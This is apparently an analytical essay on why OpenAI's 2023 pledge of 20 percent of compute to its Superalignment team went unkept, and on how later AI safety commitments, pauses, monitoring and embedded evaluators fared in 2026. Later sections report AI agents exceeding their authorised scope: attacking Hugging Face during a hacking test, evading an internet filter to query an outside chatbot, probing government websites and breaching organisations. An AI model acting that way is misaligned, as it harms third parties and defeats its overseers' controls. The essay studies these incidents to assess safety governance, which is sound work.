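The team may instead have suffered because it lost Sutskever's protection when his attempt to oust Altman failed in November 2023. If so, it should have had enough compute until then and too little afterwards.

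OpenAI's leaders may instead have come to prefer testing current models over researching future ones. If so, compute should have moved to other safety teams, and the company's overall safety effort should have held steady or grown.

It is also possible that OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge because the pledge's purpose was to recruit and retain staff. If so, the team would have been short of compute from the first quarter, there would have been no agreed way to calculate the 20 percent, and the shortfall would not have surprised executives.

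### Products and rival models

In April 2026, OpenAI's president told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company would not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. Brockman said the pain of deciding how to allocate compute "goes up, not down, over time". He named limited compute as one of the reasons OpenAI had just given up video generation as a product. He did not list alignment as a priority, but he was ranking applications, so the omission proves little.

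Brockman spoke almost two years after the Superalignment team ended, so his remarks show how OpenAI treats work outside its priorities, not what it did in 2023. The evidence about that period is Leike's complaint about "shiny products" and the researchers' belief, which OpenAI disputes, that the company was reserving better hardware for profitable work. The prediction about other research is untested, because nobody has reported how often OpenAI refused GPUs to non-safety teams.

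The timing of the pledge weakens this explanation. OpenAI made it seven months after releasing ChatGPT, when the company already knew that chips were scarce and that it had serious rivals. Competition could explain why a sincere pledge failed if the pressure turned out much worse than the leaders expected, but if they did expect it, they promised compute they had reason to think they would want back.

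Competition also leaves companies some choice about safety. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI's lawyers got Rosie Campbell, a former employee who testified for Musk, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. If she is right, two competing companies made different decisions about safety. In September 2026, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, by its own account "at a real competitive cost", so its leaders can accept a competitive disadvantage when they think the danger is serious enough.

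Mowshowitz argues, without giving figures, that OpenAI spends less on alignment than would be wise "even on a pure commercial basis". If that was already true in 2023, competition can't have required the shortfall, though leaders under pressure could still have misjudged what was good for the business.

The growth prediction has somewhat more support. Roon's claim that OpenAI's alignment programme had plenty of compute by 2026 would be expected if the shortage was worst before the company's great expansion, but also if OpenAI had come to value alignment more.

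### The loss of Sutskever

The timing evidence best supports the explanation that the team lost its protector. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, and Leike's posts fit their account. But their account implies that there were already problems before the crisis, as the dissenting source said outright and Murati's reported remark to Leike suggests.

Sutskever's position may also have been weaker in July 2023 than it looked. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports his testimony that his concerns about Altman's leadership began around November 2022, some eight months before he and Leike announced the pledge. He was the team's protector, but he was already losing confidence in the chief executive whose support it needed. He may even have wanted a published number because he did not trust a private assurance,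 although he does not say this in his reported testimony. There is no evidence that Altman knew of his doubts at the time.

Roon wrote that when OpenAI dissolves a team, it "usually has more to do with people than functions". This fits Superalignment, whose end became public the same week both its leaders left. But he was making a general point in defence of his employer and did not address the GPU requests.

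Sutskever's loss of influence can't explain why the team needed a protector. If OpenAI had set the compute aside in July 2023, no one would have had to argue for it each quarter. His fall could make a bad situation hopeless only because the team's compute was already open to negotiation.

### A preference for testing current models

Mowshowitz quotes Altman as telling The New Yorker, "My vibes don't match a lot of the traditional A.I.-safety stuff." The magazine also contrasted Altman's early warnings with his June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he acknowledged that alignment remained unsolved but compared the problem to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram.

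These statements came after the team had gone, as did Altman and Brockman's post stressing rigorous testing and tight feedback, which they published the day after Leike's criticism. They may have been describing a view that had guided the company's budgets for months, or they may have later found a good argument for decisions they had made for other reasons.

The argument is reasonable, because researchers can quickly find out whether a method works on an existing model but may wait years to find out whether it works on superintelligence. Leike accepted this too. He told AXRP that he liked working inside OpenAI partly because his team needed a signal of whether its work was useful, and that the team's methods ought to help align GPT-5. The team's published papers were also experiments on existing models, so OpenAI's leaders were not choosing between practical engineers and pure theorists.

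If OpenAI had moved compute from long-term to near-term safety, the near-term teams should have been doing well. Leike did not think they were. When he left, he listed security and monitoring alongside alignment among the areas that needed much more of OpenAI's effort. He was talking about preparation for the next generations of models, so his list does not show that product safeguards were short of compute, but it does suggest that his complaint was broader than a dispute over which kind of safety research to fund.

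A change in research taste therefore explains why OpenAI spread the remaining staff across other teams better than it explains the earlier refusals. It would also help explain why the company did not find a new leader and keep the team together.

### A promise for recruitment and retention

Altman first talked about a prize, and according to the New Yorker account that Mowshowitz relays, he "seemed to waver" before settling on an in-house team. Anyone inside or outside the company could win a prize, and the sponsor would have to find the money. An in-house team gives researchers who are worried about superintelligence a reason to work at OpenAI, and the company could promise compute over four years without spending anything on the day of the announcement. The change is therefore consistent with a wish to keep staff, but it also has an innocent explanation, because researchers outside OpenAI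 could not experiment freely on GPT-4 and a prize would not have given them the GPUs.

Leike later said the pledge was an effective "retention tool", but that describes its effect, not Altman's purpose. In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours that the commitment showed OpenAI was serious and that "Nobody forced them to" make it. He also suggested comparing the 20 percent with what OpenAI had previously spent on alignment rather than on capabilities, and said that by this measure it was much more than a threefold increase. Leike may have been one of the people the pledge helped to retain, so his confidence doesn't show what Altman intended.

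OpenAI was at least open about using the pledge to recruit. It put the 20 percent in the opening summary of its announcement and said in the next sentence that it was looking for "excellent ML researchers and engineers to join us". That was reasonable, because a laboratory that really meant to spend a fifth of its compute on alignment would need people to use it and would advertise the commitment.

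OpenAI also had unusual reasons to care about how its staff saw its mission. Its early programmers took large pay cuts to work for what Altman told them would remain a pure non-profit. Years before the pledge, executives discussed raising money by playing national governments off against each other, but dropped the plan after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, who was then advising the company, told The New Yorker that Altman always seemed to give more weight to the risk of losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says he was not serious about the plan. Mowshowitz thinks Altman kept using promises of grand safety investments to recruit.

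The evidence that OpenAI never budgeted the compute is stronger than the evidence of anyone's motive. The team received its GPUs through the ordinary quarterly process, nobody gave it a formula for the 20 percent, and Murati's reported remark suggests that at least one senior executive never thought the figure was achievable. Leike's careful definition of the base, which included purchase orders, is slight evidence against this, because it suggests somebody had thought about what the number meant. Nobody outside OpenAI can be certain without its internal budgets for the second half of 2023.

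Saying that OpenAI never budgeted for the pledge is also a weaker charge than saying it never meant to keep it. Companies often announce a goal before they work out how to pay for it, and Altman could have sincerely hoped to find the compute.

### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations can be true together. The strongest version of the lost-protector explanation, in which the team had all it needed until November, contradicts the claim that OpenAI never budgeted the compute. But a team with no guaranteed budget could have relied on Sutskever's influence for a few months and then lost that too. This would fit what all of Kahn's sources said if the one who traced the problem to the beginning and the five who noticed a deterioration were describing different parts of the same decline.

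Competition can also explain the missing budget. If GPUs were so valuable in July 2023 that no executive would take a fifth of them from products and new models, OpenAI had a commercial reason never to set that share aside. On this account, the team never had the compute, so rivals did not cause it to lose any later.

OpenAI was competing for researchers as well as customers. Anthropic also worked on alignment, and it later hired Leike, so OpenAI had more reason to make a generous promise than a company without such rivals would have had. But competition for customers also gave it a reason not to provide the promised compute.

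OpenAI most likely made a promise that helped with hiring, did not protect the compute, and let more profitable work have the GPUs. Sutskever's fall probably made things worse. The leaders' preference for near-term testing mattered more at the end. The least certain part is whether Altman expected to keep the promise, which only a handful of people know.

### How a sincere promise can fail

A promise can be sincere when it is made and still be broken later. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that the best policy to announce may not be the best one to carry out when the time comes, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

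One of their examples is the patent, a temporary monopoly that a government promises inventors so that they will spend money on research. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it, so a government that looked only at the present situation would refuse the patent. But inventors who foresee this will not invent. In another, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain. If people build there anyway, its best response is to protect them with dams and levees, and people who know this build there.

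Kydland and Prescott's proof uses two periods. Let x₁ and x₂ be what people do in each period, π₁ and π₂ the government's policies, and W the outcome everyone wants to maximise. What people do in the first period depends on the policy they expect in the second. When the government makes its plan, it should therefore count this effect of π₂ along with the others:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂W/∂x₁ + ∂W/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁)

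The first factor is how much the expected policy changes people's early decisions, x₁, and the second is how much those decisions matter. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a government that chooses again leaves the term out. Its choice is still the best only if the term is zero.

For OpenAI, x₁ is a researcher's decision to join or stay, and π₂ is the compute the company later supplies. The promise of compute influences the researcher's decision. After the researcher has joined, giving the GPUs to a product team can't undo that decision, so the leaders have one less reason to keep their promise.

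None of this requires greed or short-sightedness. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, called the result surprising because it appears even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict of goals. Kydland and Prescott wrote that myopia was not the cause. Their policymaker considers the whole future, but nothing makes later policymakers consider how people's expectations of them affect decisions now.

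Their remedy was to follow a rule instead of deciding again each time. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* defines a rules framework as one in which policy has to follow a plan specified in advance. OpenAI announced what sounded like a rule, 20 percent over four years, but then allocated compute at its discretion through a quarterly budget.

The comparison is imperfect in two ways. First, unlike an inventor, who can't take back an invention, researchers can resign, and many did, so OpenAI still had some reason to satisfy them after they joined. Second, the people in Kydland and Prescott's model anticipate how the government will behave. Researchers who reasoned that way would have discounted the pledge from the start, and it would have done little to retain them. By Leike's account it was effective at retaining them, so they must have trusted OpenAI's leaders or thought that breaking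 such a public promise would hurt the company more than it did.

### A condition for keeping the pledge

That cost can go into a simple condition. Let q be the compute a company owes, v the value of each unit in its best other use, R the cost to the company of being seen to default, and S the value of the safety research as its leaders judge it. They keep the pledge while

R + S ≥ vq

In an example with invented numbers, a company owes 100 units of compute, each worth $1 million elsewhere, so keeping the pledge costs it $100 million. Its leaders value the safety research at $60 million and expect an open default to cost $50 million in lost trust. Together these come to $110 million, slightly more than the cost of the pledge, so they keep it.

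Now suppose a rival releases a better model and v triples. Keeping the pledge then costs $300 million, but R and S still add up to $110 million, so the leaders drop it even though none of them has changed their mind about safety. R would have to be $240 million, almost five times as high, to save the pledge. Compute might also become more useful for safety research as models improve, but even if S triples too, to $180 million, R has to more than double.

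A pledge can fail without any change in v, which is Kydland and Prescott's problem in its pure form. Suppose keeping the promise costs $100 million, and the benefits are $60 million of safety research and $70 million in recruits whom the promise attracts. The promise is then well worth announcing. Once the recruits have arrived, though, the $70 million no longer depends on delivery. If outsiders can't tell whether the company has delivered, R is zero, and the leaders have only the $60 million of research to weigh against the $100 million cost.

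The factors in the other explanations also change the sum. A powerful insider can raise R by threatening to resign or go to the board, and leaders who come to prefer a different kind of safety work will give S a lower value.

| Invented case (amounts in $ million) | v | R | S | R + S | vq | Pledge kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 50 | 60 | 110 | 100 | Yes |
| Compute triples in value elsewhere | 3 | 50 | 60 | 110 | 300 | No |
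| The team loses its protector | 1 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 100 | No |
| Leaders come to prefer other safety work | 1 | 50 | 40 | 90 | 100 | No |
| Outsiders can't detect a default | 1 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 100 | No |

Losing a protector breaks this pledge only because the margin was already thin, while a tripling of v would break even a pledge with R and S totalling $290 million. OpenAI's v may not have risen nearly that much. By Friar's figures, the company's revenue and data-centre power both grew about tenfold from 2023 to 2025, so revenue per gigawatt stayed near $10 billion a year. That is an average, though, and an additional chip can be worth much more than the average one when a company is turning work away, as Brockman's remarks suggest OpenAI was. Still, GPUs were probably very valuable to OpenAI from the start, which fits better with the company never funding the pledge than with a sudden shortage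 ending it.

The condition also treats the pledge as all or nothing, but leaders can provide part of what they promised. If outsiders can't tell partial delivery from full delivery, leaders have little reason to provide more than they would have without a promise. The 1 to 2 percent that the team reportedly received may have been about what it would have received anyway.

OpenAI had done little to ensure the public would know if it broke the compute pledge. Leike told AXRP that if the team missed its four-year research goal, it would have to tell the public. The company made no similar commitment to report how much compute it had supplied. When Kahn exposed the shortfall, he asked whether anyone should trust OpenAI's other public commitments, and several of the team's researchers left over the following months. Both hurt OpenAI, but its revenue still grew tenfold.

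### What sort of test was it?

The Superalignment pledge tested whether a company can set aside compute that its products also need. Leike wanted AI to do nearly all the research. He told AXRP that there was "something really beautiful about recruiting AI", because an AI workforce grows much faster than a human one and expanding it only requires buying more GPUs. The plan therefore depended on GPUs, which were OpenAI's scarcest resource.

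He also argued that automation would help alignment more than capabilities, because alignment had far fewer people and so would gain more from extra labour. That holds only if alignment gets enough compute. Once GPUs can do the work of researchers, a company that allocates GPUs is also allocating research staff. A safety team with 20 percent of the compute could run one automated researcher for every four the company could run on everything else, compared with one for every 66 if it had 1.5 percent.

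Slow research led by people depends much less on compute. A small group working on theory needs salaries, time and perhaps access to models, but it takes few chips away from the next product, so it could have survived every refusal that Kahn described. The risk is that the company builds and releases new systems before the group has finished, or stops listening to it. OpenAI's shortage of GPUs is therefore almost no evidence of whether such a group could last.

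The episode may not be a good test of protected resources. Such a test would require a company to set compute aside, face growing pressure to use it elsewhere, and then either leave it alone or take it back. If OpenAI never budgeted the 20 percent, it skipped the first step, and the episode tested only whether a public announcement could substitute for a budget. There is also no version of OpenAI without competitors to compare it with. Without competitors, the same executives might have found the compute easily, or they might have had less need to impress alignment researchers and never made the promise.

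## Have other safety commitments held under pressure?

AI companies have made some real sacrifices for safety since 2023, but most lasted a few weeks and came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI has broken up two more teams, and Anthropic has withdrawn a promise to stop development if its safeguards fell behind. In the second half of 2026, both companies delayed training or releases and said the delays had hurt them. Nearly everything outsiders know about those delays comes from the companies.

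### Two more teams and a withdrawn promise

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, where Rosie Campbell worked, advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. In October 2024, the team's leader, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would move the team's members to other groups. He wrote in his farewell essay that neither the world nor any frontier lab was ready. He left because he wanted to publish more freely and to judge the industry from outside it. OpenAI said it supported his decision.

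When Brundage left, OpenAI reassigned the AGI Readiness team's staff instead of finding a new leader, as it had with Superalignment. But it had never promised the team a budget or a set duration, and Brundage's stated reasons for leaving did not include a shortage of resources. The case therefore provides some evidence about how OpenAI organises safety work but little about whether it keeps its promises.

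The newsletter Platformer reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, a group of six or seven people formed in 2024. OpenAI told TechCrunch that this was routine reorganisation, and it made the team's leader, Josh Achiam, its chief futurist. The team's main job was to explain OpenAI's mission to employees and the public, so disbanding it was a smaller loss to alignment research than disbanding Superalignment.

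Anthropic's reversal resembles the compute pledge more closely because it concerned a written commitment. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. It removed that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

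Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead. He and his colleagues argued that if a careful company stops and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace. OpenAI has never openly cited competition to explain what happened to its compute pledge, which it says it is still keeping.

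Kaplan's argument has some merit, but the new policy drops the promise to pause where it mattered most. A company in a close race is most tempted to train without adequate safeguards, and the new policy lets it continue. The rule was hardly needed for a company with a long lead, which could pause without falling behind. The old promise lasted 29 months, and Anthropic never announced a pause under it.

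### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed further incidents in which two outside testing partners saw its models act beyond the intended limits of a test.

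OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for succeeding. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September statement *Path to Astra*.

A second pause followed within a month. The Press Trust of India reported that, according to OpenAI, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident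 in its additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI can judge.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' summary, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had begun rolling out the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month, so it still had a new flagship to sell without the update.

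OpenAI says the September pause had a "real competitive cost" but has not put a figure on it. It also complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. A company that believes its rivals are less careful has reason to expect a pause to put it at a disadvantage, so the complaint makes OpenAI's claim more believable, though it doesn't show how much the pause set the company back.

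No outside body has confirmed how long the pauses lasted or what they covered. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two staff members to investigate the July attack with a researcher from another organisation. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had only six days on site in total. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had significantly worse judgment than human researchers. Their investigation covered the attack, so it doesn't serve as an audit of the pauses.

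OpenAI's own GPU data is the nearest thing to confirmation. It shows GPUs moving away from Astra's training in August, mostly to other models. Pausing a model therefore requires a different sacrifice from the compute pledge. The company loses time on that model but can use the chips profitably elsewhere, whereas the pledge required OpenAI to give the chips to alignment.

A complete halt would have been a much larger sacrifice than the pledge. In the example where OpenAI's capacity triples each year, 11 days of its compute in the fourth year equals everything it owes on the best-supported reading, so switching off every chip for two weeks in August 2026 would have given up more compute than OpenAI needed to keep the 2023 promise in full. OpenAI did not do this, but the promise had become small compared with decisions the company was now willing to consider.

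### Monitoring as a running cost

The monitoring that OpenAI described in August 2026 uses compute for as long as it operates. It increases the compute used for monitored inference (running models, not training them) by up to about 20 percent, and none of the extra goes to research.

Monitoring takes more compute as the business grows, whereas OpenAI most plausibly pledged a fixed amount in 2023. If a system needs 100 units of compute, monitoring it takes another 20. If use triples, monitoring takes 60 units, and its share stays the same.

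Monitoring is also probably more likely to survive budget cuts. Managers could deny the Superalignment team compute just by turning down its requests, but to cut monitoring, somebody has to decide to watch the agents less. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to continue, since customers will hesitate to buy agents that might attack another company. That makes monitoring a weak test of whether OpenAI will spend compute on safety when there is no commercial benefit. The figure also comes from OpenAI itself, and outsiders could not easily tell if the company later monitored a smaller part of its systems.

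### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His newest example was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. He wrote that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes the passage in full.

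He called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including some senior leaders, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens of others, many of them from the teams that train and run its models. This is the closest either company came in 2026 to the 2023 pledge, because it takes a scarce resource away from building better models and gives it to safety. It is also easier to verify, since people are easier to count than chip-hours and the employees would know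 if they had not been moved. But how much they achieve will depend partly on the compute they get.

Anthropic had also held back the general release of some new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models commercially and inside the company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

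A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. That is plausible, but Superalignment's researchers knew about their compute shortage for months before Kahn reported it, and most of them never gave their names.

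The best evidence that Anthropic delayed pretraining a new model is the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading. In listing the risks to investors, the company wrote that it had recently chosen to delay the pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. The blogger who found this disclosure was otherwise scornful of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But the blogger accepted that Anthropic had moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties. None of OpenAI's pauses has comparable support.

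The commercial cost is harder to see. Customers still got new products: Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise therefore does not prove that investors welcomed the six-week delay, though they evidently did not treat it as a disaster.

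Anthropic also says it made a longer sacrifice earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic was delaying its best model in the same month that it withdrew its promise to pause. It was still willing to slow down, but only at its own discretion, and Superalignment's researchers had found that they could not rely on OpenAI's discretion.

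### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on the subject, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI soon matched the promise. Anthropic's evaluators were to check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the process that trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and he considered them the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

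Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also pledged that OpenAI would do the same with evaluators, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee level" access.

According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the company began to define the arrangement ten days later by publishing four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations.

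| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which employees they can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff and any further access |
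| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Anthropic's commitment was to "ongoing" access, while two of the four OpenAI projects have fixed terms of weeks or months. An employee can normally talk to colleagues without permission and read internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation.

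The clearest verdict comes from Transluce, an OpenAI partner. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is "not comparable" to either employee-level or employee-like access. Transluce hopes to do a longer assessment with OpenAI in early 2027 and so had good reason to stay on friendly terms, which gives its criticism more weight than criticism from outsiders.

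The gap is widest in the evaluators' duties. Mowshowitz observes that none of the four projects covers the main job in Amodei's description, checking whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo, for example, will look for models that subvert their developers, but its team is not assigned to check whether OpenAI really stopped training in September. None of the four will audit how much compute OpenAI gives to alignment either, so the agreements do not help settle the dispute over the 2023 pledge.

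According to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that the METR project was "less expansive" than METR's proposal.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. All had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the July attack, and according to Mowshowitz, they said the new structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that during his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. The three may have a grievance, because OpenAI reportedly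 fired them for sharing information improperly in work with outsiders, but they also knew how much an employee could see.

OpenAI defends this as a beginning. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. She also said assessors could ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI had not approved. The company also has secrets to protect, which an evaluator with free access to its code could leak to a competitor. These are good reasons to start with a pilot, but they applied equally on 12 September, when Altman made the promise without any such limits.

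In its announcement, OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed on 29 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. In the accord, OpenAI had agreed only to independent assessments of its safety controls, a commitment that is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge. In 2024, the company similarly defended the compute pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general.

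Still, the November agreements give outsiders much more information than they ever had about Superalignment's compute. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Apollo Research has negotiated similar rights. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal.

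The assessors published their terms, so critics could compare them with Altman's promise within a day or two of the announcement, about nine weeks after he made the promise. The public didn't learn of any problem with the compute pledge for ten months, and then only through a group of anonymous sources.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are both doing something useful by letting evaluators in, but that neither provides the full employee-like access it promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he attributes this partly to the need to protect intellectual property, which makes such access expensive and annoying. If he is right, the obstacle is not specific to OpenAI or Altman.

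### Scores on the White House commitments

These cases made news, so they could give a misleading picture of how companies usually behave, but one study looked more broadly. On 21 July 2023, sixteen days after the compute pledge, OpenAI and six other companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release and protecting model weights. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

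OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent. The average was only a little over half, so signing the same list did not make companies behave alike. They scored lowest on securing model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Some of those zeros may be unfair, because a company with excellent security might not want to describe it. A company can also earn credit for publishing a policy that its staff ignore. Researchers who have only public documents can't do much about either problem. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades companies on openness, faces the same limit. Its *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for explaining how it acquired its training data, because OpenAI described this only in general terms. That is a fair grade for disclosure, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI broke a promise.

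OpenAI's high score is compatible with its treatment of the Superalignment team. The White House commitments include prioritising research on the risks AI poses to society, but they set no amount of money, staff or compute. OpenAI could therefore score well by publishing research and safety reports while refusing its own researchers' requests for GPUs. The companies mostly committed to tests, reports and procedures, which require far less than a fifth of a company's chips. The study suggests that the leading companies keep many visible promises that take few resources, but it doesn't show how they treat promises that take far more.

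### Did it take an incident?

OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence that it would protect safety work when it isn't under public scrutiny, because both followed incidents that had become public or were about to. By August, customers, journalists and politicians were questioning OpenAI about agents that had attacked another company. By November, California was suing it over what the state's attorney general counted as 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro. Pausing may have been the least damaging option for OpenAI, whatever its leaders thought about safety.

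In the invented example where compute tripled in value, keeping the pledge cost $190 million more than it was worth to the leaders. A public attack could make up that difference by bringing lawsuits, lost customers and the threat of regulation, even if the leaders cared no more about safety than before.

However, the incident also gave OpenAI new information, because it learned in July that its agents could do something it had not intended and had failed to prevent. A company that cared only about safety would also have paused at that point. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have paused if nobody outside the company had found out. The best evidence that it might have is its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, when it acted on its own internal tests before the model had caused any known harm. But it shelved the model days after the September pause, when a second failure would have been especially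 embarrassing.

Anthropic's record is a better answer to the objection. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible suspicion of one had caused the six-week delay. But he had given two reasons for wanting to slow down, the speed of recent progress and the attack on Hugging Face, and he urged every company to act as if the attack had happened to it. So a public incident did influence Anthropic, even if it was mainly another company's. Anthropic had also disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during tests.

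The hold on Mythos is the best counterexample, because Anthropic says it began in February, five months before the attack on Hugging Face. It lasted about four months, and Amodei says the company lost part of its lead as a result. If he is right, a company will sometimes put safety ahead of competition even without a scandal. But the evidence is the word of Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote his account months later, in the weeks before the company went public.

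Keeping the 2023 pledge would have been harder for a company than even the most costly of these delays. Leaders need to decide on a pause only once, usually in response to a visible danger, and can expect to return to normal afterwards. To fund Superalignment, OpenAI's leaders would have had to favour it in 16 consecutive quarterly budgets, to guard against a danger from systems that did not yet exist. No company in these cases has sustained a comparable commitment for four years.

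| Case | Can outsiders measure it? | Duration | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge | Only in part: 20 percent of an unpublished base | Four years, to July 2027 | Concern about future superintelligence | Team reportedly got 1 to 2 percent of total compute and ended after ten months; OpenAI says it is keeping the pledge |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams | No target to measure | No promised term | Departure of the leader (AGI Readiness); reorganisation (Mission Alignment) | OpenAI reassigned the staff in 2024 and 2026 |
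| Anthropic's promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Barely: Anthropic judged its own safeguards | 29 months | Competitors moving ahead | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | Release date only | About four months, by Amodei's account | No public incident at the time | Released in June 2026 |
| OpenAI's August pause | Partly, through OpenAI's own GPU data | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Attack on Hugging Face | Training resumed |
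| OpenAI's September pause | No | No fixed end | Agent that evaded an internet filter, or probes of government sites | OpenAI made resumption depend on new safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes: the public can see whether it is on sale | No fixed end | Poor results in internal tests | October release shelved |
| OpenAI's monitoring | No: the 20 percent is OpenAI's estimate | Continuing | Agent incidents of summer 2026 | In use, but not a research budget |
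| Altman's pledge of embedded evaluators | Yes: assessors published their terms | Matched a promise of "ongoing" access; agreements include terms of six weeks and four months | Attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's example | Partly kept |
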